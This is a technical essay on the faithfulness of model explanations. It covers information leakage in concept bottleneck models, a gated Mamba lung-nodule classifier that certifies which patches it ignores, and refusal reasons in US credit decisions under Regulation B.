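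Another cause is easier to fix. Answerers often train on human explanations but then have to read generated ones. Kunz and colleagues studied this with a classifier that also read the input. On a later set of commonsense explanations, retraining the classifier on generated explanations raised its accuracy from 25% to 46%. On e-SNLI, retraining raised accuracy from 84% to 87%, still below the 90% the classifier reached without explanations.

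It is unclear whether the language models of 2025 and 2026 have closed the gap between pipelines and joint models, because recent experiments mostly address related questions. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that explanations from GPT-4o raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 17 to 19 percentage points over no explanations, but left it 10 to 12 points below the accuracy with human explanations. This measures how useful the explanations are, but does not compare a pipeline with a joint model. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the explainers GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini receive the correct answer along with the question, whereas a pipeline's explainer has to work it out.

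Newer models could probably close the gap on easy tasks, since an explainer that can label a pair correctly can also write the label into its explanation. A useful comparison would therefore have to control for this leakage and use new sentence pairs. *MorphNLI* (2025) warns that SNLI, which has been public for about a decade, is probably in GPT-4o's training data.

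## Concept bottleneck models and the extra information in their concepts

The e-SNLI explainers could choose their own words, and that choice could signal the label. A concept bottleneck model removes the choice because its designer fixes a list of concepts in advance, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and the explainer only scores each one. Every explanation covers the same list, so the model can't encode an answer in which features it shows, as the digit classifier did. But the scores can still carry more information than the concept names suggest.

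### How the models work

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design for use with modern neural networks. An encoder g turns an image x into one score per concept, ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f computes the answer from the scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). In one application, the encoder scores ten clinical signs on a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and the predictor grades the severity of arthritis. In the other, the encoder scores 112 attributes of a bird and the predictor names one of 200 species. Both applications need training images on which people have marked the concepts.

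Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

1. Independent: the encoder learns to predict the true concepts, and the predictor separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
2. Sequential: the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
3. Joint: both learn at once, by minimising label error + λ × concept error. A small λ lets the encoder bend its scores in whatever way helps the label.

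Scores can also be hard (yes or no) or soft (a probability or a logit, the unbounded number from which a network computes a probability). The table shows the errors of the three versions and of an ordinary network with no concepts.

| Model | X-ray grading error (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
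| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network on X-rays. On birds, only the jointly trained version came close to the ordinary network. All three versions got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong.

The main attraction of the design is that people can correct its concept scores. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that score, and the predictor then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the grading error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, using the true values made the grades slightly worse. Its predictor seems to have relied on information in the scores other than the concepts.

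### What a score can carry beyond its concept

Researchers call this extra information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a definition for each of two kinds. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the label. Inter-concept leakage means that the score tells us more about some other concept j than the true value of concept i does:

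I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Task leakage means that the score tells us more about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Concepts often go together, and a useful concept has to say something about the label, so only the excess counts as leakage.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both kinds with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if at least one concept is present. The scores below are invented to show how one number can convey the information of two.

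| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.6 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 |

If a screen shows every score above 0.5 as "present" and the rest as "absent", the model is right about concept 1 every time. But the screen hides the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, which reveals whether concept 2 is also present, and the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, which determines the label.

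If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the true value of concept 1 carries 0.31 bits of information about the label, while the score carries 0.81 bits, enough to determine the label. The score also carries one full bit about concept 2, whereas the true value of concept 1 carries none.

Suppose the predictor has learned to answer "yes" whenever the first score is above 0.25, and to ignore the second score. It is always right. Someone looks at a case from the second row, sees that concept 1 is absent, and changes its score from 0.4 to 0. The correction is accurate, but it changes the answer from "yes" to "no", which is wrong. Correcting the second score too would not help, because the predictor doesn't use it.

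The coupling guarantee holds because the predictor reads only the scores, but it covers the exact numbers, not the words "present" and "absent". Showing the numbers would hardly help, because most people would take 0.4 to mean that the model was unsure.

Parisini and colleagues trained three models on this problem. The hard model gave concept scores close to 0 or 1, except for some uncertain cases near 0.5. A soft model with λ = 1 had almost the same concept accuracy, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label. In a soft model with λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

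They also describe how this could cause harm in medicine. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

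### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the two kinds of leakage into scores. Their concepts-task leakage score, CTL, for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits. In the invented example, CTL for the first concept is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.62. Their interconcept leakage score, ICL, similarly compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

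Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified images of simple shapes, both with 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the labels. When they replaced all the scores with the true concepts, one model still got every label right, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. Both CTL and ICL distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for an earlier leakage measure ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

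The leakage scores also helped to identify causes. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero in soft models, and it was higher with logits than with probabilities. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using too simple a label predictor increased it in 7 of 9. A predictor that can only add up weighted concept scores can't represent a label that depends on combinations of concepts, so training rewards the encoder for computing the combinations and including the results in the concept scores.

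CTL has a weakness that follows from its definition. If a score is a poor guide to its own concept but contains extra information about the label, the loss and the gain can cancel out. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this with a conditional measure:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Leakage is the information the concept scores contain about the label beyond what the true concepts provide. To estimate it, the researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with that amount. A few were negative, which is impossible for real information, so small values need caution.

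None of these measures detects a predictor that bypasses the scores. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant looks almost free of leakage only because it predicts the label from the image instead of its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without examining the scores directly, by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about an image or its class, so a model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's experiments found strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which gets its concepts from other AI models instead of human annotators.

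### Adding the missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for predicting anything else. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

The proposed remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for everything in a score that the true concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, it works like this:

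1. Add random noise to each score, so that small differences become hard to read.
2. Pull the score towards +3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent.
3. Set a weight γ for this pull. A higher γ leaves less room for scores to differ between two images that both have the concept.

To test the remedy, the experimenters left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the listed concepts already did. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a minimal one at high γ. All figures are percentages.

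| Data set | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, minimal | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the first two data sets, the remedy removed all the extra information, and accuracy fell by more than half. Most of the ordinary models' accuracy had therefore come from properties that were not on the list. These models had even encoded information that didn't help predict the label, such as the orientation of the shapes. On CIFAR-10, the remedy removed little of the extra information from the scores.

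### The case for leakage

Few people would want to use a model that is right 25% of the time, even if its explanations are more faithful than those of a model that is right 99.9% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are normally incomplete, because they are expensive to make and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A list without "scales" makes it hard to recognise reptiles. When a list is incomplete in this way, I(Y; X | C) is above zero, meaning that the image X contains information about the label Y that the listed concepts C do not. A concept bottleneck model can use that information only if the information leaks through the concept values.

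Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes to control leakage and not to eliminate it. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part that a person can correct and a residual part R that holds everything else. Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

1. Sufficiency: the residual holds all the information about the label that the listed concepts lack, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
2. Localisation: what a concept adds to the prediction of the label sits in the part that a person can correct, and not somewhere in the residual.

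Training can encourage the first condition by also penalising the label error that remains after every concept is set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this error is the same as maximising sufficiency. No such proof exists for localisation, but the penalty could plausibly encourage it too, because if corrected values always arrive in the same place, reading the concept there is simpler for a network than storing a second copy elsewhere.

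The main experiments used bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, a hybrid, had 500 additional numbers that the encoder could use for anything. It was compared with an independently trained model that had very little leakage.

| | Hybrid with the new penalty | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept quality (area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

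The hybrid gained almost 26 percentage points in accuracy, and its concept scores were about as good. Simulated human corrections also improved it. Without the penalty, large hybrids hardly responded to corrections when the concept list was incomplete, so Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but claims that it doesn't have to. The pattern held on four more data sets, with some exceptions. With a list of only nine animal attributes, some models were initially more accurate than the independent one but got worse as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

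Critics also say that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that they rarely define interpretability in a testable way, and that the hybrid does well by the usual measures. Its label predictor adds up weighted inputs, so its weights can be compared with those of the independent model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid without the penalty shared 2.01 with the independent model.

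### What survives if some leakage is benign

The accuracy argument is strong. If the list lacks something the task needs, a model confined to the list can't recover it, and losing 26 points of accuracy is a serious drawback for most uses.

The evidence that the hybrid is interpretable is weaker than it looks. The five largest weights may belong to the same concepts, but the hybrid has 500 other inputs, whose small contributions can add up to more than those five. These other inputs must matter a good deal, since the hybrid names far more species correctly than the listed concepts alone would allow. A person who sees only the 22 concepts can't tell whether they determined the answer for a particular bird or hardly affected it.

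Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, whether it leaks or not. This reply seems to confuse the true label with the model's answer. A model without leakage will misidentify many birds if the list is too short, but its wrong answers still follow from the list. In the hybrid model, the coupling guarantee holds only for the concepts and the 500 numbers together, so the numbers can affect the answer in ways that someone who sees only the concepts can't trace.

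Sufficiency requires this bypass, because the residual is supposed to contain any fact that helps predict the label and is not on the concept list. In a model with benign leakage, a fact's absence from the list therefore doesn't guarantee that the model doesn't use it.

Responding well to corrections is also a doubtful sign of interpretability. In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, an ordinary network with no direct training on concept labels learned to respond well to corrections because the penalty had overwritten some of its internal numbers with true concepts during training. This shows that the penalty is effective, but also that a largely opaque network can pass the test. Parisini and colleagues found a related problem in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". In some of these models, the list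 matching the concept's true state carried more information about the label than the other. A correction then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative list, regardless of what the concept means.

Espinosa Zarlenga later helped to test how far the promise about corrections holds. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, while a correct intervention does arbitrarily large harm. The reason is that a correction changes the concept score but leaves the residual as it was. The predictor may never have seen that combination in training, and nothing in the two conditions limits how it responds. (Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the conditions can't guarantee good interventions, since these also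 depend on the predictor.)

In practice, people will correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues simulated this on birds, with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting every concept made the models slightly better than correcting none. But along 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level with no corrections. Adding a second penalty, for cases where one more correction makes the answer worse, reduced this to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. The harm was usually small, with an average peak of 0.0054 in units of the training loss, compared with 0.0198 after full correction in models with neither penalty. However, these are averages over many birds, and they could hide a larger harm in a single case, which is what would matter to a doctor correcting one patient's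 record.

Parisini and colleagues conclude instead that if the list of concepts is incomplete and nobody can supply the missing ones, the task is not suited to a concept-based model. That is too strict for identifying birds, where a leaky model that people can usefully correct is better than an inaccurate one. It is much more reasonable for the cancer example, where a doctor needs to know what the recommendation is based on. Benign leakage can preserve accuracy and, with suitable training, make most corrections helpful, but we can then no longer claim that the listed concepts account for the answer.

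### Whether yes-or-no scores restore the guarantee

Rounding every score to yes or no before it reaches the predictor would seem to solve the problem. In the invented example, 0.6 and 0.9 would both become "yes", which would remove the hidden message about the second concept. The screen would also show exactly what the predictor reads, so the coupling guarantee would cover the explanation people see.

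Researchers disagree about whether this ends leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that hard models have no leakage by definition, while Makonnen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hard scores also leak, though less. The disagreement may come partly from differences in training, because Parisini and colleagues use "hard" only for models whose two parts are also trained independently. In those models, the encoder is not trained to help predict the label, and the predictor is trained only on true concepts, so it cannot learn a code for extra information.

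If the two parts are trained together, rounding the concepts to yes or no limits the extra information they can carry but doesn't eliminate it. Eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 256 cases, enough to identify any of 200 bird species. An encoder could use eight of its 112 concepts as a code and predict the other 104 correctly. If the code matched the truth half the time, an average of only four answers per bird would be wrong, or 3.6%. Koh and colleagues measured an error rate of about 3% in models with no such code built in, so high concept accuracy would not rule out a code.

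Rounding also lowered accuracy on MPI3D, where two designs that give the predictor yes-or-no values reached only 24.2%, much the same as the minimal model. Rounding doesn't change the numbers inside the encoder, either. In one of the two designs, those numbers still removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about the hidden properties, as much as in an ordinary concept model. The predictor no longer receives them, but anyone who inspects them to understand the concepts could still be misled.

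Even with independent training and hard scores, how the encoder detects each concept remains unexplained. It may mark "black wings" as present because of something other than the wings. Koh and colleagues tested this indirectly by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one type of scene, and in the test they shuffled the scenes. The concept models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for an ordinary network, so the concepts gave some protection. But the concept models also got about 7% of the attributes wrong, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the background had affected their attribute predictions.

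## A lung-nodule model that provably ignores parts of the scan

A concept score does not show which part of an image it came from. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes a test that hides a bird's tail, along with more and more of the area around it. Even large masks did little to change the models' confident predictions about the tail, which suggests that the models inferred its colour from other parts, such as the chest. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia built a concept bottleneck model that shuts out parts of the image before it computes any concept. It classifies lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous, in four steps:

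1. Cut a CT image of the nodule, 64 × 64 pixels in size, into 64 patches of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Compute a gate value between 0 and 1 for each patch. A patch with a value of exactly 0 is closed.
3. Combine the open patches into six concept scores. These estimate ratings that radiologists give to nodules, such as how round the nodule is and how spiky its edge looks.
4. Predict from the six scores alone whether the nodule is malignant.

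On images held out from training, the gates closed about two thirds of the patches. The guarantee covers only those, and not patches that are partly open. (The six scores can leak extra information, as in other concept bottleneck models, but the gates act before that step.)

### Five paths past a closed gate

The model's central part is a block of Mamba, a type of network that reads its input in order and keeps a running summary (its state). For each patch, the block computes a step size, Δ, that controls how strongly the patch changes the summary. According to *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the design, a small Δ "persists the state and ignores the current input". Making Δ small therefore looks like the obvious way to exclude a patch, and a map of Δ values looks like a record of which patches the model used. *EVM-Fusion* (Yang, 2025) includes such maps among the built-in explanations of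 a medical image classifier.

But a patch can reach the block's output by five paths, and closing Δ blocks only one of them.

| Path | What it does with a patch | Must it be closed in a single block? | In stacked blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution input | Blends the patch into the next three positions | Yes | Yes |
| Step size Δ | Sets how strongly the blend changes the summary | No | No |
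| D shortcut | Adds the blend to the output without going through the summary | No | No |
| z branch | Multiplies the output at the patch's own position by a value computed from the patch | Only if the concept scores use closed positions | Yes |
| Residual | Adds an unchanged copy of the patch to the block's final output | No | Yes |

Suppose patch 20 is closed and its step size is 0, so nothing enters the summary at position 20. But the convolution has already blended patch 20 into positions 21, 22 and 23. If those patches are open, their own step sizes let some of patch 20 into the summary. The block also reads the patches in reverse order, which spreads patch 20 to positions 19, 18 and 17.

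If the block replaces patch 20 with zeros before the convolution, none of the blends contains anything from patch 20, so the summary can't either. The step size at position 20 no longer matters, because anything that enters the summary there comes from neighbouring open patches. The same is true of the D shortcut, which uses the same blends. The proof is essentially that, with the mask fixed, the block computes the summary entirely from the inputs to the convolution, which are zero for every closed patch.

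The z branch and the residual read the patch directly, but they affect only the patch's own position. With a single block, giving closed positions zero weight when computing the concept scores, which don't use the residual, is enough to prevent a leak. If a second block follows, it may open a position that the first one closed and read the information z and the residual left there. Parveen and Zia tested this on pairs of untrained blocks. Closing the convolution input, z and the residual prevented any leak. Leaving z open changed the output by up to 0.36, and leaving the residual open changed it by up to 225.

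### Knocking out one path at a time

Parveen and Zia also tested trained models, because a proof can omit a path and a program can differ from its equations. They divided the patients into five groups, held out each group in turn, and trained from three random starting points each time, which gave 15 models. For each model, they fixed the masks and overwrote the closed patches with air or random noise. They recorded the largest change in any logit on the held-out images, and repeated the test with some gates switched off. The table shows six of their ten configurations.

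| Gates left on | Largest change in a concept logit | Largest change in the malignancy logit | Models with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five paths | 0 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| All except Δ | 0 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Convolution input only | 0 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| All except the convolution input | 5.44 | 5.02 | 0 of 15 |
| Convolution input only, without excluding closed positions from the concept scores | 5.98 | 4.14 | 0 of 15 |
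| None | 6.69 | 5.40 | 0 of 15 |

The zeros are exact because the gate multiplies the closed patch by 0, which removes whatever it contained. When the conditions failed, the largest changes ranged from 4.1 to 6.7, which shows that the test can detect an open path. The sizes of these changes are a poor guide to real scans, because the noise had a standard deviation of 50, while real pixels lie between 0 and 1.

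Δ may still matter for accuracy. Switching off its gate in the trained models made their predictions slightly worse, but these models had learned with the gate in place. To find out what it contributes, someone would have to train new models without it.

The guarantee and the test also apply beyond Mamba. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to vision transformers, another common type of image network. It compares early masking, which hides the background before the second network processes the image, with late masking, which hides it after the network has mixed background information into the rest. The comparison used bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, with correct outlines of the birds as masks. On the hardest group of images, such as waterbirds on land, the model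 was right 97.2% of the time with early masking and 84.0% with late masking.

### Accuracy with and without the gates

Parveen and Zia measure accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant nodule a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Network | With the six concepts | Without concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.8454 | 0.9079 |
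| Vision transformer | 0.8725 | 0.8760 |
| Mamba, no gates | 0.8428 | 0.8692 |
| Mamba with gates | 0.8425 | – |

The gates made almost no difference (0.8425 against 0.8428), but the comparison is not quite even, because the gated model also learned from outlines that radiologists had drawn around the nodules for half of the training patients. A version trained without the outlines reached only 0.8041. The gated model's concept scores also matched the radiologists' ratings fairly weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.51 for the convolutional network.

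These results all come from one public dataset, LIDC-IDRI, using 764 nodules from 348 patients and one image slice per nodule. "Malignant" means that radiologists gave the nodule an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and Parveen and Zia left out nodules rated close to 3. Guo, Yu and Yin (2026) point out in *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy* that these ratings are not diagnoses confirmed by pathology. *3D multi-view convolutional neural networks for lung nodule classification* notes that the dataset has diagnostic data for only 157 patients. An AUROC of 0.84 therefore measures how well the model agrees with radiologists on the clearer cases, not how well it detects cancer.

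The model's performance on other data is unknown. Parveen and Zia had set aside 183 nodules for a final test, but they consulted them three times during development and so did not use them for their results. The drop on new data could be large. Guo and colleagues trained a different model on another collection of scans, and it scored 0.891 on that collection but 0.702 on LIDC-IDRI. Part of that drop may come from the different definition of malignancy. The guarantee about closed patches holds on any dataset because it follows from the architecture.

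### A certificate for one mask

The model computes its mask from the scan, so the content of a closed patch is part of the reason it is closed. Let m(x) be the mask for a scan x, and let f(x, m) be the output for that scan under a mask m. Parveen and Zia prove that

f(x′, m(x)) = f(x, m(x))

for every scan x′ that differs from x only in the closed patches. The mask on the left is still the one from the original scan. If someone gives the altered scan to the model, the model computes a new mask, so a certificate for the whole system would need

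f(x′, m(x′)) = f(x, m(x)).

People are asking about the second equation when they ask whether different tissue in the closed area would have changed the diagnosis, or when they want proof that a protected attribute did not influence a decision.

The second equation failed for an earlier version of the model, where filling the closed patches with air re-opened all of them. Air contains no tissue, so a closed gate in that version did not simply mean the patch was empty. That version was trained without nodule outlines, and the final model may respond differently.

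The equations support a guarantee between the two. Each gate value depends only on its own patch, and the gate closes when the patch's score is about −2.4 or lower. If someone replaces a closed patch with other content that keeps the gate closed, the mask and the system's output stay the same. Anyone with the model can check a particular replacement by computing its score.

Computing each gate from a single patch also prevents the kind of encoding seen in the digit experiment. A gate can still signal something about its own patch, but it can't classify the whole nodule and encode the result.

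A certificate covering every possible replacement would be undesirable here, because if a closed area contained a second nodule, a good model should open those patches and take the nodule into account. A doctor might still want to know that ordinary variation in the surrounding tissue would not change the result, which requires a certificate for a limited range of changes.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, define such a certificate. A set of input features is a "robust sufficient reason" if the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other features take within a fixed distance of the original. This covers the whole system, but it fixes only the class, not the exact scores. Even checking one set is computationally hard for a neural network, and the paper proves that finding the smallest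 such set belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than NP-complete ones. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to propose small sets and to withstand attacks on the remaining features. This makes the sets more reliable but doesn't prove that they are sufficient, because an untried attack could still change the class.

Another solution is to choose the masks without looking at the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this to defend image classifiers against an attacker who places a small sticker somewhere in a picture. It runs the classifier many times, each time with a different rectangle hidden, and combines the answers. The rectangles lie on a fixed grid, arranged so that at least k of them completely cover the sticker wherever it is. The attacker can't influence where the rectangles go, so the sticker has no effect in at least k of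 the runs. When the check succeeds, the certificate therefore covers the whole procedure. But it applies only to one rectangular sticker of limited size, and the hidden rectangles don't show what the classifier relied on.

### What the gates show about the diagnosis

Knowing which patches the model could not use doesn't show whether the remaining ones explain its answer, and neither does the model's accuracy. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can match on every measure of predictive performance and still depend on different inputs. Parveen and Zia therefore tested the gate maps separately and wrote down the pass criteria before each experiment.

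One of their tests comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It compares the explanations of a normal model with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. If randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans doesn't change an explanation, the explanation can't be about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Parveen and Zia shuffled the concept and malignancy labels among the training images but kept the nodule outlines correct. The retrained models predicted malignancy no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Yet their gate maps had a rank correlation of 0.993 with those of the real models, about the same as the 0.992 between two real models that differed only in their random starting points. The gates had learned where the nodule was from the outlines, and the labels made no visible difference to the maps.

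A map that correctly marks the nodule should look much the same whatever the labels are, so the result is less damning than it may sound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a similar point about a related test, which randomises a model's weights. That test's results depended on the data. Maps from trained and random models were easier to tell apart when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Lung images centred on a single nodule contain little else to highlight. Still, a person can't tell from the open patches whether the model has learned anything about cancer.

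The maps from the model's separate gates for each concept also failed the test, with a correlation of 0.753 between shuffled and real models and 0.750 between two real ones. When Parveen and Zia removed the part that all six concepts shared, the correlation between two real models was only 0.078. The part specific to each concept was therefore mostly noise, so the maps are not good evidence that, for example, the roundness score came from one area and the texture score from another. Parveen and Zia advise against presenting them as explanations of the concepts.

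Even within the open area, other methods rank the patches by importance better than the gate values do. To compare rankings, Parveen and Zia replaced patches with air, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the malignancy score changed. A higher result means the ranking finds influential patches sooner. The gates scored 0.905, against 0.655 for a random order, but three post-hoc methods scored between 0.927 and 0.937. The best of them, which treats Mamba's calculations as a form of attention, beat the gates in all 15 models. Parveen and Zia acknowledge that the measure may favour gradient-based methods.

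They also removed the 16 highest-ranked patches from every image and trained a new classifier on what was left. A lower AUROC for this classifier meant that the removed patches contained more useful information. They ran this test on the usual images and on images shifted by 24 pixels, so that the nodule was no longer in the middle.

| Patches removed | AUROC, centred images | AUROC, shifted images |
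|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| 16 at random | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| 16 ranked highest by the gates | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| 16 ranked highest by the attention method | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| The middle 16 | 0.647 | 0.886 |

On centred images, removing the middle of the picture did more damage than removing the patches the gates ranked highest, so always picking the centre, without looking at the image, would have worked better than the gates. On shifted images, the gates clearly beat that rule, and their top 16 patches covered 69% of the nodule on average. This shows that the gates follow the nodule rather than just marking the centre, but this experiment and the one with shuffled labels each used only one random starting point.

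The post-hoc methods give closed patches no importance in this model, so their rankings stay within the certified area. Parveen and Zia suggest using the gates to mark which patches the prediction can depend on, and a post-hoc method to rank those patches.

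## Credit decisions that must not use a protected attribute

A US lender that refuses an application must say why, and may not base the refusal on certain facts about the applicant, such as race or sex. A coupled system looks well suited to both duties because its second stage receives only the stated reason. If that reason never mentions race, the lender might hope to show that race played no part in the decision. That would be a non-use certificate, a proof or test result showing that a piece of information could not have affected the answer, together with the conditions under which this holds.

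### The legal duties in late 2026

Both duties come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and from Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation. The protected grounds are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of certain consumer rights.

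The CFPB's official commentary on refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The reasons must still be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that lenders cannot simply cite their internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

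Lenders can comply without a coupled system. Under the commentary, they may work out the reasons after scoring, for example by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, despite recent changes. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that in May 2025 the agency withdrew a circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. But the duty itself is in Regulation B, and *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, lists refusal notices among the parts left untouched.

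Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately affected a protected group. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, states that the Act does not provide for this test. Since 21 July 2026, a neutral criterion breaks the regulation only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on protected grounds. A credit-scoring system may not use any protected characteristic except age as a variable.

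NCLC says the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages, as do some state laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the new rule in a lawsuit in Washington, and two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. What a lender has to prove therefore depends on the type of loan and the state, and the courts may change it again.

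### True reasons that follow the group

Consider an invented lender with 1,000 applicants, 500 in each of two groups. Two statements are true of every applicant: A, "your credit history is short", and B, "your income is steady". The lender's system has two stages:

1. The explainer reads the whole file, including the applicant's group, and cites A or B. It cites A for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2.
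2. The answerer reads only the cited statement. It refuses the application if the statement is A and approves it if the statement is B.

The system refuses credit to 400 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2. Every refusal letter gives a true reason that the answerer acted on, no letter mentions the group, and the coupling guarantee holds exactly.

The reasons nevertheless reveal a good deal about the group. Write h(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. The group is a fair coin flip before anyone sees the reason, and someone who sees the reason can guess the group with 80% accuracy, so

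I(G; E) = 1 − h(0.8) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

The decision carries the same 0.28 bits, the most that the data-processing inequality allows, because each reason always leads to the same decision.

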